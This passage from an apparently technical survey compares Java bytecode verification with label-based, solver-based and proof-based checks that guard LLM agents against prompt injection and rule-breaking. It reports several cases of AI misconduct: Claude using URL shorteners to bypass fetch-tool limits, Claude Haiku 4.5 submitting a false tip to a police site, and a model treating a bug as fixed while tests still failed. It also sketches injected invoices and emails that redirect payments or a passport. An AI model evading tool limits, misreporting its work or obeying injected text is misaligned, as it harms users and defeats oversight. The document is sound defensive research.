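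Meijer's policy for Michelle's assistant names one source and one sink, so a developer with three private sources and four ways of sending data out would need twelve policies to cover every pair. With labels, the developer describes each of the seven tools once.

The policy also covers only data that reaches the body of an email, so it would not forbid the "Good morning" message. And it depends on exact names. In Meijer's example, the plan calls `fetch_mail` but the policy names `fetch_email`, so a tool that matched names literally would find no source and accept the leak.

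SPA, which Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, presented in August, comes closest to the invented checker above. The model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| `retrieve` | loads a result saved from an earlier request |
| `tool` | calls a tool |
| `q-llm` | has a quarantined model turn text into structured data |
| `display` | shows something to the user |
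| `condition` | runs one of two branches |
| `loop` | repeats steps for each item in a collection |

The language leaves out arithmetic, text templates and user-defined functions. A condition can make only one simple test, such as whether two values are equal. These limits make it easy to see which data each step depends on.

Whoever deploys the agent chooses the labels and gives each tool f a limit on the secrecy of its inputs and a minimum level of trust. Each tool also has an output label, λout(f), because a tool like `fetch_mail` returns private data even when its inputs are public. For a step s that uses variables x1 to xn, SPA computes

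```
λ(s)      = pc ⊔ λ(x1) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xn)
λ(result) = λ(s) ⊔ λout(f)
```

where pc is the context's label and ⊔ is the least upper bound. If λ(s) breaks either of the tool's limits, SPA rejects the whole plan before any step runs. It checks both branches of a condition, each in a context that includes the condition's label. An item the user may not see doesn't cause a rejection, though. SPA replaces it with a redaction mark and shows the rest.

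A variable that a plan sets inside a branch disappears when the branch ends, so the model couldn't write the plan that failed at step 7. It would have to put each `send_email` call in its own branch. SPA never has to combine a variable's labels where branches meet, and can check the plan in a single pass.

When SPA rejects a plan, it gives the model no reason and no second attempt. Girrens and Wang made this choice so that the model can't keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. It also makes false rejections more harmful, because a harmless plan fails even when a small change could have saved it.

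Labels also last from one request to the next. In one example, a user asks on Monday for an invoice from Acme, but an attacker has altered the invoice to show the attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The model sees only a description of the saved invoice, so instructions hidden in the invoice can't affect the new plan. The account number is still labeled untrusted when the plan retrieves it, so SPA rejects the payment if the payment tool requires trusted input.

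It would also reject the payment if the invoice were genuine. SPA has one trust requirement for all of a tool's arguments, so it can't require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as future work.

### When the model reads data between steps

Costa and colleagues built FIDES for agents that choose each action after seeing the last result. FIDES labels the conversation with the least upper bound of the labels on everything the model has read. Every call the model requests takes on the conversation's label, since any part of the conversation might have influenced it.

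FIDES checks two policies just before each call:

- An agent may take a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The second policy limits the damage of a prompt injection but doesn't prevent one, because an attacker could still make the agent send Michelle's data to someone who is authorized to see it but isn't the intended recipient.

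With these policies alone, a single untrusted email would stop the agent from taking any further consequential action. FIDES therefore hides any result that would raise the conversation's label. The model receives only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to another tool. If Michelle wants her three latest emails forwarded to a colleague, the model can forward them without reading them. The policy can allow this because the recipient and the decision to send are trusted, even though the message is not.

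FIDES tracks direct flows of data but not leaks through the agent's choices, so someone who can see the sequence of calls might infer private information. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because full noninterference would in practice forbid most calls with public effects once an agent had read private data.

ELBA takes a similar approach with LIO, an existing Haskell library. A program has a current label, which rises as the program reads data. For example, if it downloads a page from `phony.com`, the label records that this site may have influenced everything the program does next. If the program then tries to write somewhere that requires more trusted data, LIO raises an error.

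To keep its current label low, a program can hand the reading to a subagent inside a function called `toLabeled`. The subagent's label rises, but its answer comes back sealed, so the outer program's label stays the same. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a subagent that reads untrusted data and writes a direct message. The outer program passes the sealed message to this tool:

```
sendDM :: User -> Labeled DCLabel Message -> DC ()
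```

The tool checks the message's label before sending it. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, the subagent can use tools, as long as its current label allows each call.

Haskell's type checker ensures that the model's program uses only LIO's operations, but LIO compares the labels at run time, so it may stop a program partway through. The invented checker and SPA avoid this by checking labels in advance, but they need the whole plan.

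TACIT does its main secrecy check when it compiles the code. A program can compute with a `Classified` value only through a method called `map`, which applies a function to the contents and wraps the result in `Classified` again. The function must have an empty capture set, so it can't write files or use the network:

```
secret.map(s => s.length)                // accepted
secret.map(s => { file.write(s); s })    // rejected
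```

The function can't open the file system itself either, because Odersky and colleagues made `requestFileSystem` require a capability that a pure function can't have. A separate method, `reveal`, returns the bare contents but requires a `CanAccess` capability that the agent doesn't get.

`Classified` also prevents most leaks through conditions. A test on a secret returns a `Classified` boolean, which ordinary code can't branch on. Code inside `map` can branch on the secret, but it can't act on the outside world. Its running time can still depend on the secret, and TACIT does not protect against leaks through timing or through whether a program finishes.

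`Classified` protects private data but does not mark untrusted data. TACIT treats the text of a web page as ordinary text, so an attacker's page can still influence what the agent does within its capabilities.

### Proving that labels work

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee for any agent program, including programs that write and run new code. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language with operations for prompting a model and for copying or clearing a conversation. Every value has a label, as does the conversation. When the model replies with code, the code runs in a context with the conversation's label, so its results can't have a lower label.

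They proved a version of noninterference that allows for the randomness of language models. Take two inputs that differ only in data an observer may not see, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of each result the observer could see. The theorem guarantees that there is an ω such that

```
μ ≤ ω,   ν ≤ ω,   and the probabilities in ω add up to at most 1
```

Suppose an agent answers "yes" with probability 0.6 for one inbox and otherwise never finishes. For another inbox, it answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.3. The theorem permits this because an ω that assigns 0.6 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no" covers both cases. The theorem excludes an agent that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for one inbox and "no" with probability 0.9 for the other, because ω would have to add up to 1.8, which is more than 1. If the agent always finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be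 identical.

The proof compares each program with a version that replaces every computation the observer is not allowed to see with a dummy value. This version behaves the same for both inputs and gives every visible result at least as often as the original, so its probabilities can serve as ω.

The theorem holds whether or not the model behaves well. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean and also proved that the interpreter that runs the agents matches the language's definition.

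The guarantee doesn't cover leaks caused by a program failing to finish, and a run that breaks a policy counts as unfinished. For example, LLMbda stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a private branch, and stopping can reveal which branch ran. The model of the language also treats tools and data sources as part of the program. For real tools, the developer still has to label the data correctly and put checks on every sensitive action.

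### Who may lower a label

Under these rules, a label can never become less restrictive, which is sometimes too strict. A count of Michelle's unread emails is labeled private because the emails are private, though she may not mind sharing the count. The amount on an invoice is labeled untrusted, though she wants the invoice paid. Useful agents therefore need exceptions. Security researchers call an exception declassification when it makes private data public, and endorsement when it makes untrusted data trusted.

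One option is to limit how much information untrusted data can carry. In one LLMbda example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories. The program then applies the `endorse` operation to the category and uses it as the subject line of a reply. An attacker can influence which category appears but can't add any text. FIDES can include an answer's type in its label, so a policy could accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse untrusted text.

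A short answer can still be harmful, however, because one bit is enough to approve a payment. Many short answers can also add up to a long one, and FIDES's type labels don't reflect how many were combined, so two yes-or-no answers together have the same label as one.

The user can also make the exception. Zhou and colleagues report that Prudentia, a successor to FIDES from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, lets users endorse data or approve single actions while the agent runs. Michelle would again get approval requests, but only for actions that the labels don't already show to be safe, and she might read them because there would be fewer.

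Leaving the choice to the agent would undermine the check. A Java compiler can supply the types for a StackMapTable because the verifier can compare them with the code. A checker cannot test a claim that an email is safe to publish this way, because that depends on what Michelle wants and not on anything in the plan. If the model could lower labels freely, an attacker who misled it could get it to declassify the inbox and then send it, and every step would pass the check.

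Garby and colleagues nevertheless let the model endorse data in their own test agent, because some tasks are impossible otherwise. They limit the risk by having the model decide what to endorse while it writes the plan, before it reads any outside data. They also prove that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted data. But endorsement can still lead to a bad action. In one of their test tasks, the agent has to read a file and make the payment it describes. An attacker replaced the file's contents with another payment request, and the agent's plan endorsed it. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an overly permissive model from endorsing everything.

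Costa and colleagues point to a related safeguard, robust declassification, which prevents untrusted data from influencing the decision to release a secret. Without it, an attacker could make the inbox public by emailing the assistant a request to do so.

A developer can often replace the model's judgment with a specific check. For the Acme invoice, the payment tool could compare the account number with the one in the company's own supplier records and endorse the number only if the two match. The decision would then depend on a record that the invoice's sender can't change.

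## How tool actions differ from machine instructions

Java's `iadd` bytecode instruction adds two integers the same way on every machine and in every program, and does nothing else. A tool call such as `send_email` has consequences outside the program, and its declared types describe only a small part of them. Developers can describe more by stating what must be true before and after each call. This makes some tools much more like instructions, but several differences remain no matter how detailed the description is.

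### State that changes after the check

While a Java method runs, no other program can change its stack or registers, so whatever the verifier established about them stays true. Tools work with data that other people and programs can also change. If a payment tool checks Acme's account number against the company's supplier records, and a clerk enters Acme's new bank details a second later, the money goes to the old account even though the check was correct.

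One response is to check the workspace immediately before each call, as *StateMirror* (2026) describes for coding agents. A call counts as "hallucinated" if any condition it relies on, such as the existence of the file it edits, is false at that moment. A sound call can therefore become hallucinated a minute later if the workspace changes.

Late checks still fail if two agents act at once. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents that share a $100,000 budget. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each checks only its own part of the state, where its payment is within the rules, so both pay and spend $105,000 in total. Sterling's remedy is to let only a "meta-agent" change the shared state. It compares every proposal with the rules for the whole system, so it would approve one payment and refuse the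 other.

This works for a budget that the system controls, but not for a hotel's prices, which the hotel can change without going through the agent's checker. A tool's description can still allow for such changes. If a booking tool accepts and enforces a maximum price that includes all fees, a checker can rely on that maximum whatever the hotel charges.

### Effects that nobody can undo

When the Java virtual machine stops a method at a bad array index, it discards the method's stack and registers, so nobody has to repair them. An agent that has sent an email can't undo it this way. A specification can require extra safeguards, such as the user's approval, before an irreversible call, but it can't make the call reversible.

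Sometimes a developer can redesign the action instead. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which controls its access to tools and holds the agency's 300-euro fee. The Airlock pays the agency once the agent proves the job is done, and refunds the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass. The fee therefore remains refundable until the work is done.

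The Airlock also holds the family's passport, which has no comparable protection because a refund doesn't help once a stranger has a copy. The contract therefore forbids the agent to send the passport to anyone except the consulate.

### Arguments with a meaning of their own

The `iadd` instruction treats all integers alike, but many tools take text whose meaning depends on something outside the call. For example, if a file tool accepts `*.txt`, the argument stands for every text file in the folder, and that set of files may be different tomorrow.

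Web addresses are harder to check. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A short address leads to whatever page the service has on record, so checking the text of the address can't determine where the request will end up.

A richer specification helps more with arguments in some languages than in others. File patterns follow a few simple rules, so a specification can include a function that lists the matching files. A checker can look up a short address, but only at run time. Shell commands and other code are too expressive to analyze completely, and ordinary prose usually can't be expressed as a formula.

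Ciliberto and colleagues handle some judgments about prose with an "expert", a fixed model and prompt that both parties choose when they sign the contract. In the travel example, the expert rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent favors the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The expert rates it 5, and a repeat request returns the same recorded 5. This makes the rule precise enough to check, but the rating may still be wrong.

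### Descriptions from third parties

Every Java virtual machine must follow the same published definition of `iadd`, but a tool's description comes from its supplier, who can change it or the code behind it at any time. An attacker can use a description to mislead the model, as in Meijer's example of the mail tool. An honest supplier can also cause errors. If a booking service adds a fee after the developer has described the tool, the checker will keep approving bookings based on the old prices.

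Often nobody has written a usable description of what a tool does. *Contract2Tool* (2026) notes that research on tool contracts usually assumes the contracts already exist, and tries instead to learn them from evidence about each tool's behavior. A learned contract may be wrong about situations that the evidence doesn't include.

Adding detail to the specification doesn't remove this difference, because the checker has to trust every detail. A developer can pin a tool to one version and review its description whenever the version changes. Ciliberto and colleagues also record who is responsible for each assumption about a tool, so the parties know whom they are relying on.

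### Clicks on a screen

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, with calls like `click(640, 412)`. Like `iadd`, this call takes two integers, but its effect depends on what is at that position on the screen. It might be a "Cancel" button or a "Pay now" button, and a banner that loads late can shift one into the other's place.

When an agent clicks at a screen position, no condition on the two coordinates can make the call safe. The developer can replace the call with a function that has a more informative type, such as `pay_invoice(id)`, but somebody has to write such functions for each website. Alternatively, the software around the agent can find out which button is at that position and apply a rule to it, but this has to happen at run time and relies on the label that the page's owner gave the button.

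### A valid action that nobody wanted

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including one on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, saying it might have information about one of the murders. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic notified them in October.

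Nothing in the report suggests that an attacker was involved or that the submission was malformed. The site invites anyone to send in a tip, so a type check would have accepted this one. A data-flow check would probably have accepted it too, since the model made the tip up and revealed nobody's secrets. The problem was that the tip was false, and a checker can't generally determine whether somebody knows something about a murder.

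A cruder rule against submitting forms on real websites during tests would have prevented it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three ways to impose such a rule, from weakest to strongest. A developer can state it in the prompt, have code check it, or remove the agent's ability to break it, in this case by providing a tool that only loads pages. The last option is the safest, but it would also have ruled out many of the example tasks the model was supposed to perform. With any of the three, somebody would have had to think of the rule before the test.

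### Preconditions and postconditions

The usual way to describe an operation more fully than types allow is to give it a precondition (P) and a postcondition (Q), as Soteria does for its tools. The computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed this in 1969. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list `a`:

```
P:  |a| > 0
    findMax(a)
Q:  retval ∈ a  ∧  (∀ x ∈ a. retval ≥ x)
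```

The list must not be empty, and the result must be in the list and at least as large as everything in it. Without `retval ∈ a`, which is easy to leave out, a function that returned the largest number plus one would also satisfy Q.

Java's transition rules are simple preconditions and postconditions. The precondition of `iadd` is that two integers are on top of the stack, and its postcondition is that one integer has replaced them. Tools can be described in the same way. *ToolGate* (2026) gives `ListFiles` the precondition that the current folder exists and the postcondition that the result matches the folder's contents. The system adds the call's result to its account of the world only if both are true.

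Older planning software also describes actions by their conditions and effects, in languages such as PDDL.

### Deleting two files

Meijer's example of the user who wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` shows how easily such conditions go wrong. The tool `delete_file` takes a pattern, and Meijer first gives the tool and the whole script these postconditions:

```
delete_file(pattern)
  ensures: ∀ file. file ∈ glob(pattern) ⇒ file ∉ fileSystem

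delete_files()
  ensures: foo.txt ∉ fileSystem ∧ bar.txt ∉ fileSystem
```

Here `glob(pattern)` is the set of files that match the pattern. The call `delete_file("*.txt")` satisfies the script's postcondition, even though it also deletes every other text file.

Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which states what an operation leaves unchanged. He adds one to the tool (with a small slip in the notation corrected here):

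```
delete_file(pattern)
  ensures: ∀ file. file ∉ glob(pattern) ⇒
             (file ∈ fileSystem) = old(file ∈ fileSystem)
```

`old` refers to the state before the call, so files that don't match the pattern stay as they were. The `*.txt` version still verifies, although Meijer writes that it now fails. Suppose the folder contains `foo.txt`, `bar.txt`, `notes.txt` and `budget.xls`. The call deletes the three text files and leaves the spreadsheet alone, as the tool's frame condition requires. This also satisfies the script's postcondition, which still requires only that `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` be gone.

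The script needs a frame condition of its own:

```
delete_files()
  ensures: ∀ file. file ∉ {foo.txt, bar.txt} ⇒
             (file ∈ fileSystem) = old(file ∈ fileSystem)
```

Now the loss of `notes.txt` breaks the postcondition. A checker that doesn't know the folder's contents rejects the `*.txt` plan too, because the folder might contain a file like `notes.txt`. If the folder contains only the two unwanted files, this is a false rejection, but the model can easily avoid it by deleting them separately.

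The tool's frame condition is still necessary. Without it, a checker has to assume that a call might change anything its postcondition doesn't mention. For all the checker knows, deleting `bar.txt` could bring `foo.txt` back. The table shows the four combinations:

| Frame condition on the tool | Frame condition on the script | Delete `*.txt` | Delete `foo.txt`, then `bar.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|
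| no | no | accepted | rejected |
| yes | no | accepted | accepted |
| no | yes | rejected | rejected |
| yes | yes | rejected | accepted |

With no frame conditions, the checker accepts the harmful plan and rejects the harmless one. Only with both does it get both plans right.

Even then, the conditions cover only which files exist. A tool that deleted the right files and emptied all the others would satisfy them. Java's rules avoid this problem because the machine's state is small and each rule covers all of it. The rule for `iadd` goes from `int.int.S` to `int.S`, and the repeated S means the rest of the stack is unchanged. A similar rule for a tool would have to cover the rest of the world. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem.

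### What "satisfiable" means

Developers can leave the reasoning about such conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If some values do, the formula is satisfiable. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, use the solver Z3 in a system called ePCA. The agent submits each action in a fixed format, and ordinary code turns it into logic. The solver then examines

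```
current state ∧ action ∧ safety rules
```

If the formula is satisfiable, the action runs. If it contains a contradiction, ePCA blocks the action.

In their main example, an agent can transfer money. The state consists of the total sent so far (o), the daily limit (ℓ) and the agent's privilege level (p), which start at 0, 500 and 1. There are two rules:

```
o ≤ ℓ
ℓ ≠ 500 ⇒ p ≥ 10
```

An agent might try to get around the limit by sending 300 twice. The first transfer passes. The second would make the total 600, and since 600 ≤ 500 is false, the formula has no solution and ePCA blocks the transfer. An attempt to raise the limit also fails, because changing it requires a privilege level of at least 10.

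ePCA made the right decision every time in tests of this scenario with five models. A simpler checker that looked at each request separately missed the split transfers and was right only half the time with four of the models. The solver needed 0.44 milliseconds on average. Wu and colleagues present the tests as illustrations of the mechanism, and the scenario was their own.

A satisfiable formula shows only that the action could turn out well. This is enough in the transfer example, because the state and the amount determine the new total. But suppose the bank may add a fee of up to 50, and the agent wants to send 480. The formula is satisfiable because the total stays within the limit if the fee is zero, but a fee of 30 would bring the total to 510, which is over the limit.

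To show that an action can't break the rules, the solver has to look for a way to break them and find none:

```
current state ∧ action ∧ ¬(safety rules)   has no solution
```

With the fee, this formula does have a solution, so a checker that used it would block the transfer. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan checker that negates the desired property in this way. When its solver returns "satisfiable", the checker has found a counterexample. The same solver result can therefore be a reason to run an action or to block it.

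Both tests depend on the rules. None of the three numbers in the transfer example concerns the recipient, so a transfer of 400 to a thief passes. The proof that splitting a payment can't work also assumes that the total never goes down, which neither rule requires. If the tool accepted a transfer of −400, the agent could lower the total and then send more. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system proves only that actions don't violate the written rules, so an agent can exploit the absence of any rule the developers forgot.

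### Proofs that cover every case

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires the stronger kind of evidence. With each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the contract will hold in every case that the tool's description allows, including every possible fee. The travel contract looks like this:

```
Always:  x.spent ≤ 2000
         x.discl ⊆ {consulate}
         ∀ (h, n, m) ∈ x.booked. x.rating(h) ≥ 7
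Goal:    ∀ n ∈ {1, 2, 3}. ∃ h, m. (h, n, m) ∈ x.booked
         x.visa = granted
```

Here x is the record of the task so far, `discl` lists everyone who has received the passport, and (h, n, m) is a booking of hotel h for night n at price m. When the agent proposes a call, the Airlock determines what the agent must prove and checks the proof with Lean. If the proof is wrong, the call doesn't run and the agent gets an error message. In a sample session, an email contains an instruction to send the passport to `x@visa.io`. The agent tries to send it but can't prove that the address is the consulate's, so the Airlock blocks the call.

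Wu and colleagues object to proofs written by models because the proof might not match the action that runs. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this by having the Airlock derive the statement to be proved from the call itself, so the agent can't prove something easier instead. As with Java's certificates, the untrusted side has the harder task, which here is finding the proof. A harmless call will still fail if the agent can't find one, but language models are now much better at writing proofs.

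Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold throughout a run, even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the tools behave as described and that the Airlock's software is correct.

### Steps that a language model carries out

Some plans contain steps such as "find the cause of the bug", which no function can perform reliably. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) gives such steps preconditions and postconditions too, and uses Lean to check that earlier steps establish each step's preconditions. Before one plan ran, the check found that a step verifying a bug fix would not receive the evidence it needed from the step making the fix, because the two steps did not share a conversation.

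Lean4Agent's method assumes that if a step's preconditions are true, the model *can* produce a result that satisfies the postconditions, an assumption called LLMExec. The bytecode instruction `iadd` always pushes an integer, but a model may fail at a step it is capable of. In one run of a plan that had passed the check, the model treated a bug as fixed while tests were still failing. Lean4Agent therefore examines the record of each run afterwards, using Lean or ordinary code where it can and another language model for conditions written only in prose.

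Plans that passed the check solved an average of 58% of 50 hard programming problems across five models, compared with 43% for plans that failed it. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. Wang and colleagues compared only three passing and three failing plans for each task, and the passing plans also tended to have better retry loops, so the higher scores may partly reflect plans that were better written in general. Passing plans still failed on about two-fifths of the programming problems, so the check is more useful for finding faulty plans than for guaranteeing good results.

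### Who writes the specification

A small group of designers wrote the type rules that apply to every Java program, but researchers like Coglio were still correcting the official text years later. Agents' rules differ between companies, and a goal such as deleting two particular files may apply to only one request. Nobody can give each of these rules and goals as much attention as Java's type rules received.

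Human experts can write the lasting rules. In Sterling's method, an expert describes the field, such as medical billing, in a structured form, and a language model derives the rules from this description. Sterling points out that the system will enforce a badly written rule as strictly as a good one.

For single requests, a language model would have to translate the request into a specification, which is error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of models' translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. Current models would probably do better, but a wrong translation is hard to notice because it can still be valid PDDL.

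Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 translate plans and their goals into logic, and then used a conventional checker to decide whether each plan was valid. This gave the right answer for 96% of the plans, not counting the 7% that produced no usable result. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, it was right 99.6% of the time. The checker was reliable, but it checked the translations rather than the original plans, and some translations passed without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

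The risk is greater if the same model writes both the plan and the specification, because one misunderstanding can affect both. A model that takes "delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`" to mean "clear out the text files" could repeat that mistake in the plan and the specification, and the check would pass. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 generated both the plans and the conditions for checking them.

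People also make mistakes when they write contracts. The travel contract requires a hotel for each of three nights, but it doesn't require the hotels to be in the same city, or in the city the family wants to visit. An agent could book three well-rated hotels in three countries and still collect its fee. A real contract would presumably be longer than this example and name the destination, but somebody would have to remember to include it.

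A developer can test a specification without running an agent. For the deletion, the developer could describe a folder that also contains `notes.txt` and two possible results, one where `notes.txt` survives and one where it doesn't. The script's original postcondition accepts both, which reveals the mistake. Such tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thinks to look for, so it helps to reuse specifications. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reviewed templates for common tasks such as payments and bookings, where a correction for one user would benefit all the others.

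## Run-time checks and trusted tool code

A checker can't apply every part of a specification in advance, because some parts depend on values that don't exist until the plan runs. The Java virtual machine checks array indexes at run time for this reason, and agent systems similarly make some checks before a plan runs and others during it. Both kinds of check depend on code that must be trusted, such as compilers, libraries and tools. Most known attacks by Java applets exploited library code.

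### Checks that have to wait

When a Java method reads an array element, the verifier has already established that the value it reads from is an array and that the index is an integer. At run time, the machine only has to compare the index with the array's length.

Permission checks took more work because, when code asked to open a file, the Security Manager had to examine the chain of method calls that had led to the request. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016) explains that the Security Manager refused the request if any class in the chain lacked permission, so an applet couldn't get around the rules by having a library method open the file. Where there was good reason, library code could mark a request as trusted, and the check then stopped at that code.

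In both cases the static check ensures that the program can't skip the run-time check. ELBA's file library works this way too. The compiler ensures that a program passes a `Path`, and when the program narrows one during the run, the library checks that the result stays inside the original folder. The compiler can't do this check because links on the disk may change after compilation. They could also change between narrowing the `Path` and opening the file, so a library is safer if it checks again on opening.

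| System | Before the code runs | While it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Java | the instruction gets an array and an integer | the position is within the array |
| ELBA's file library | the program passes a `Path` | the path stays inside the original folder |
| ELBA with LIO | the program uses only LIO's operations | the labels allow this particular write |
| TACIT | the code uses only the capabilities that its types allow | the file, host or command is one the capability covers |
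| Soteria | every path through the plan obeys the rules | each call obeys the rules, and each result fits the tool's contract |

TACIT's library blocks any host or command that isn't on the list the agent's code requested. The list doesn't restrict what the code sends to an allowed host, so if a file-sharing site is on it, the agent can upload any unclassified file it can read.

These refusals can come halfway through a program, after it has already sent an email or changed a file. A program can reduce the risk by resolving its paths before its first irreversible step, but neither ELBA's nor TACIT's types require it to.

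TACIT also relies on run-time handling to contain errors. Dividing by zero or running out of memory stops a program, and if that happens only for certain secrets, the failure reveals something about them. Odersky and colleagues have the agent's functions return a `Try`, so that the program can wrap an error in `Classified` like any other value. They don't ban every operation that can fail, because that would rule out most ordinary code. The compiler separately prevents an error from carrying a capability out.

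### Blocking a call and recovering

Soteria proves in advance that a plan obeys the rules, and in guided mode its monitor then tests each call against the same rules. He and colleagues describe what happens if a model tries to cancel a reservation without first checking whether the passenger has flown:

1. The model looks up the reservation. No rule restricts lookups, so the monitor lets the call run and adds it to its log.
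2. The model requests the cancellation. The monitor tests the rules against the log as it would look with this call added, finds no earlier call to `No-Flown`, and blocks the cancellation.
3. The model receives a message with the rule it would have broken and the call that is missing.
4. The model calls `No-Flown`, which returns true, and requests the cancellation again. This time it goes through.

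The log contains actual values, so the monitor can test a formula such as "every cancellation has an earlier check" by searching a list, and it doesn't need a theorem prover.

Some rules depend on a call's result, which doesn't exist yet when the monitor has to decide whether to allow the call. Soteria checks these rules after the tool has acted, too late to block the call. It also compares the result with the tool's contract. If `Cancel-Resv` returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria halts the whole run, because the proof about the plan depends on the tool meeting its contract.

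A tool that fails outright, for example because of a network timeout, doesn't stop the run. The model gets the error and can try again. Retrying is harmless for a lookup but risky for a payment, because a timeout doesn't show whether the payment went through. Unless the payment tool recognizes repeated requests, the retry could make a second payment.

Simply blocking a call can leave an agent stuck. Soteria therefore shows the model its plan as a flowchart and removes branches that results rule out. If the reservation turns out to be 26 hours old, Soteria removes the branch that cancels it, leaving only the steps that are still possible. When Soteria can't fully verify a plan within its allotted attempts, it uses the best version it has and adds warnings about the rules it couldn't prove the plan follows. The monitor then has to enforce those rules alone.

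He and colleagues added these parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks and counted how often the agents broke a rule:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| with verification | 10 | 24 |
| with reusable sub-plans as well | 12 | 22 |
| with the monitor as well | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are unsurprising because the monitor blocks calls that would break the rules being counted. Without the monitor, the static check achieved surprisingly little. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini and sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, so bad plans probably caused few of the remaining violations. More likely, the model departed from good plans or broke rules that connect one turn of the conversation to another. Java doesn't have this gap because the machine runs the same instructions that the verifier examined.

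### Limits on calls and spending

The Java verifier limits the size of a method's stack but not its running time or memory use. An agent's plan can likewise pass its checks and still be wasteful. If Michelle asks for a summary of every email she has ever received, a plan that obeys every rule about data and recipients could make 40,000 calls to a paid language model.

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of steps and retries. In He and colleagues' experiments, an agent could take at most 100 steps per task, and the planner had eight retries to repair a plan. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, Soteria completed 60% in a single run with eight retries, but averaged 50.8% over five runs with three retries. It broke no rules in either case, so the tighter limit seems to have reduced the number of tasks completed without affecting safety.

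A type system could do some of the counting in advance. Zhou and colleagues mention that ELBA could be extended with types that track resource use, which could guarantee that a program stays within a bound or eventually stops. But the bound for a loop over an inbox would depend on the number of emails, which may not be known until the program runs.

Counting calls doesn't limit spending, because one call may cost a cent and the next $45,000. A spending limit has to take the price into account, and often the exact price isn't known until afterwards. Language models, for instance, usually charge by the length of the answer. The system can deal with this by setting aside the highest possible price before each call:

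```
spent + reserved + highest price of this call ≤ budget
```

If the budget is $10, the agent has spent $9.40, and the next call could cost up to $0.80, the system refuses the call, even if it would probably have cost $0.30. This is a false rejection, but the agent cannot overspend as long as the maximum prices are correct. If several agents share one budget and one counter, the reservations also prevent the overspending in Sterling's example, where two agents each made a payment that was within the rules on its own.

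The limit and the counter also have to be outside the code that the model writes, because an agent that wrote its own budget could give itself more. By contrast, a Java method can declare its own maximum stack height because that number only determines how much space the machine sets aside.

Any such limit can stop a task at a bad moment. If an agent reaches a 100-step limit after canceling one flight but before booking another, the customer is worse off than if the agent had never started. Before beginning steps that belong together, the system could check that enough of the budget remains to finish them.

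### What each system has to trust

Java's verifier checks compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. TACIT and ELBA check source code, so they have to trust theirs.

| System | What it checks | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Java | bytecode | the verifier, the rest of the virtual machine and the library |
| TACIT | Scala source code | the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime, and the local model that reads secrets |
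| ELBA | Haskell source code | the Haskell type checker and interpreter, and the library that defines the agent's actions |
| Soteria | plans and tool calls | the rules and contracts, the prover Dafny and the translation into it, and the monitor |

TACIT's programs run on the Java virtual machine, so Java's verifier can check the compiled code for ordinary type errors. It can't check capture sets, because compilation removes them. Barthe and colleagues' information-flow verifier works directly on bytecode, which shows that properties beyond ordinary type safety can be checked without having to trust the compiler. TACIT has no comparable checker for capture sets.

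Agents can send either secret or ordinary text to the local model in TACIT's list, and the answer has the same status as the text they sent. This is safe only if the model's service retains nothing between requests. Otherwise, a secret contract from one request could appear in the answer to an ordinary one, and the agent could read it. The types can't rule this out, so Odersky and colleagues leave it to whoever sets up the service to prevent it.

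Rules that match the text of commands also depend on trusted code. Zhou and colleagues cite a report that in March 2026, when several commands were joined together, Claude Code checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands. The bug was in the program that applied the rules, so even sensible rules could have failed.

None of these guarantees cover outside programs that an agent starts. Even a short list of permitted commands may allow too much. Odersky and colleagues give two examples of safe commands, and one of them is `sbt`, which builds Scala projects. But `sbt` runs build instructions that are code in the project, so an agent that can edit those instructions can make `sbt` run almost anything.

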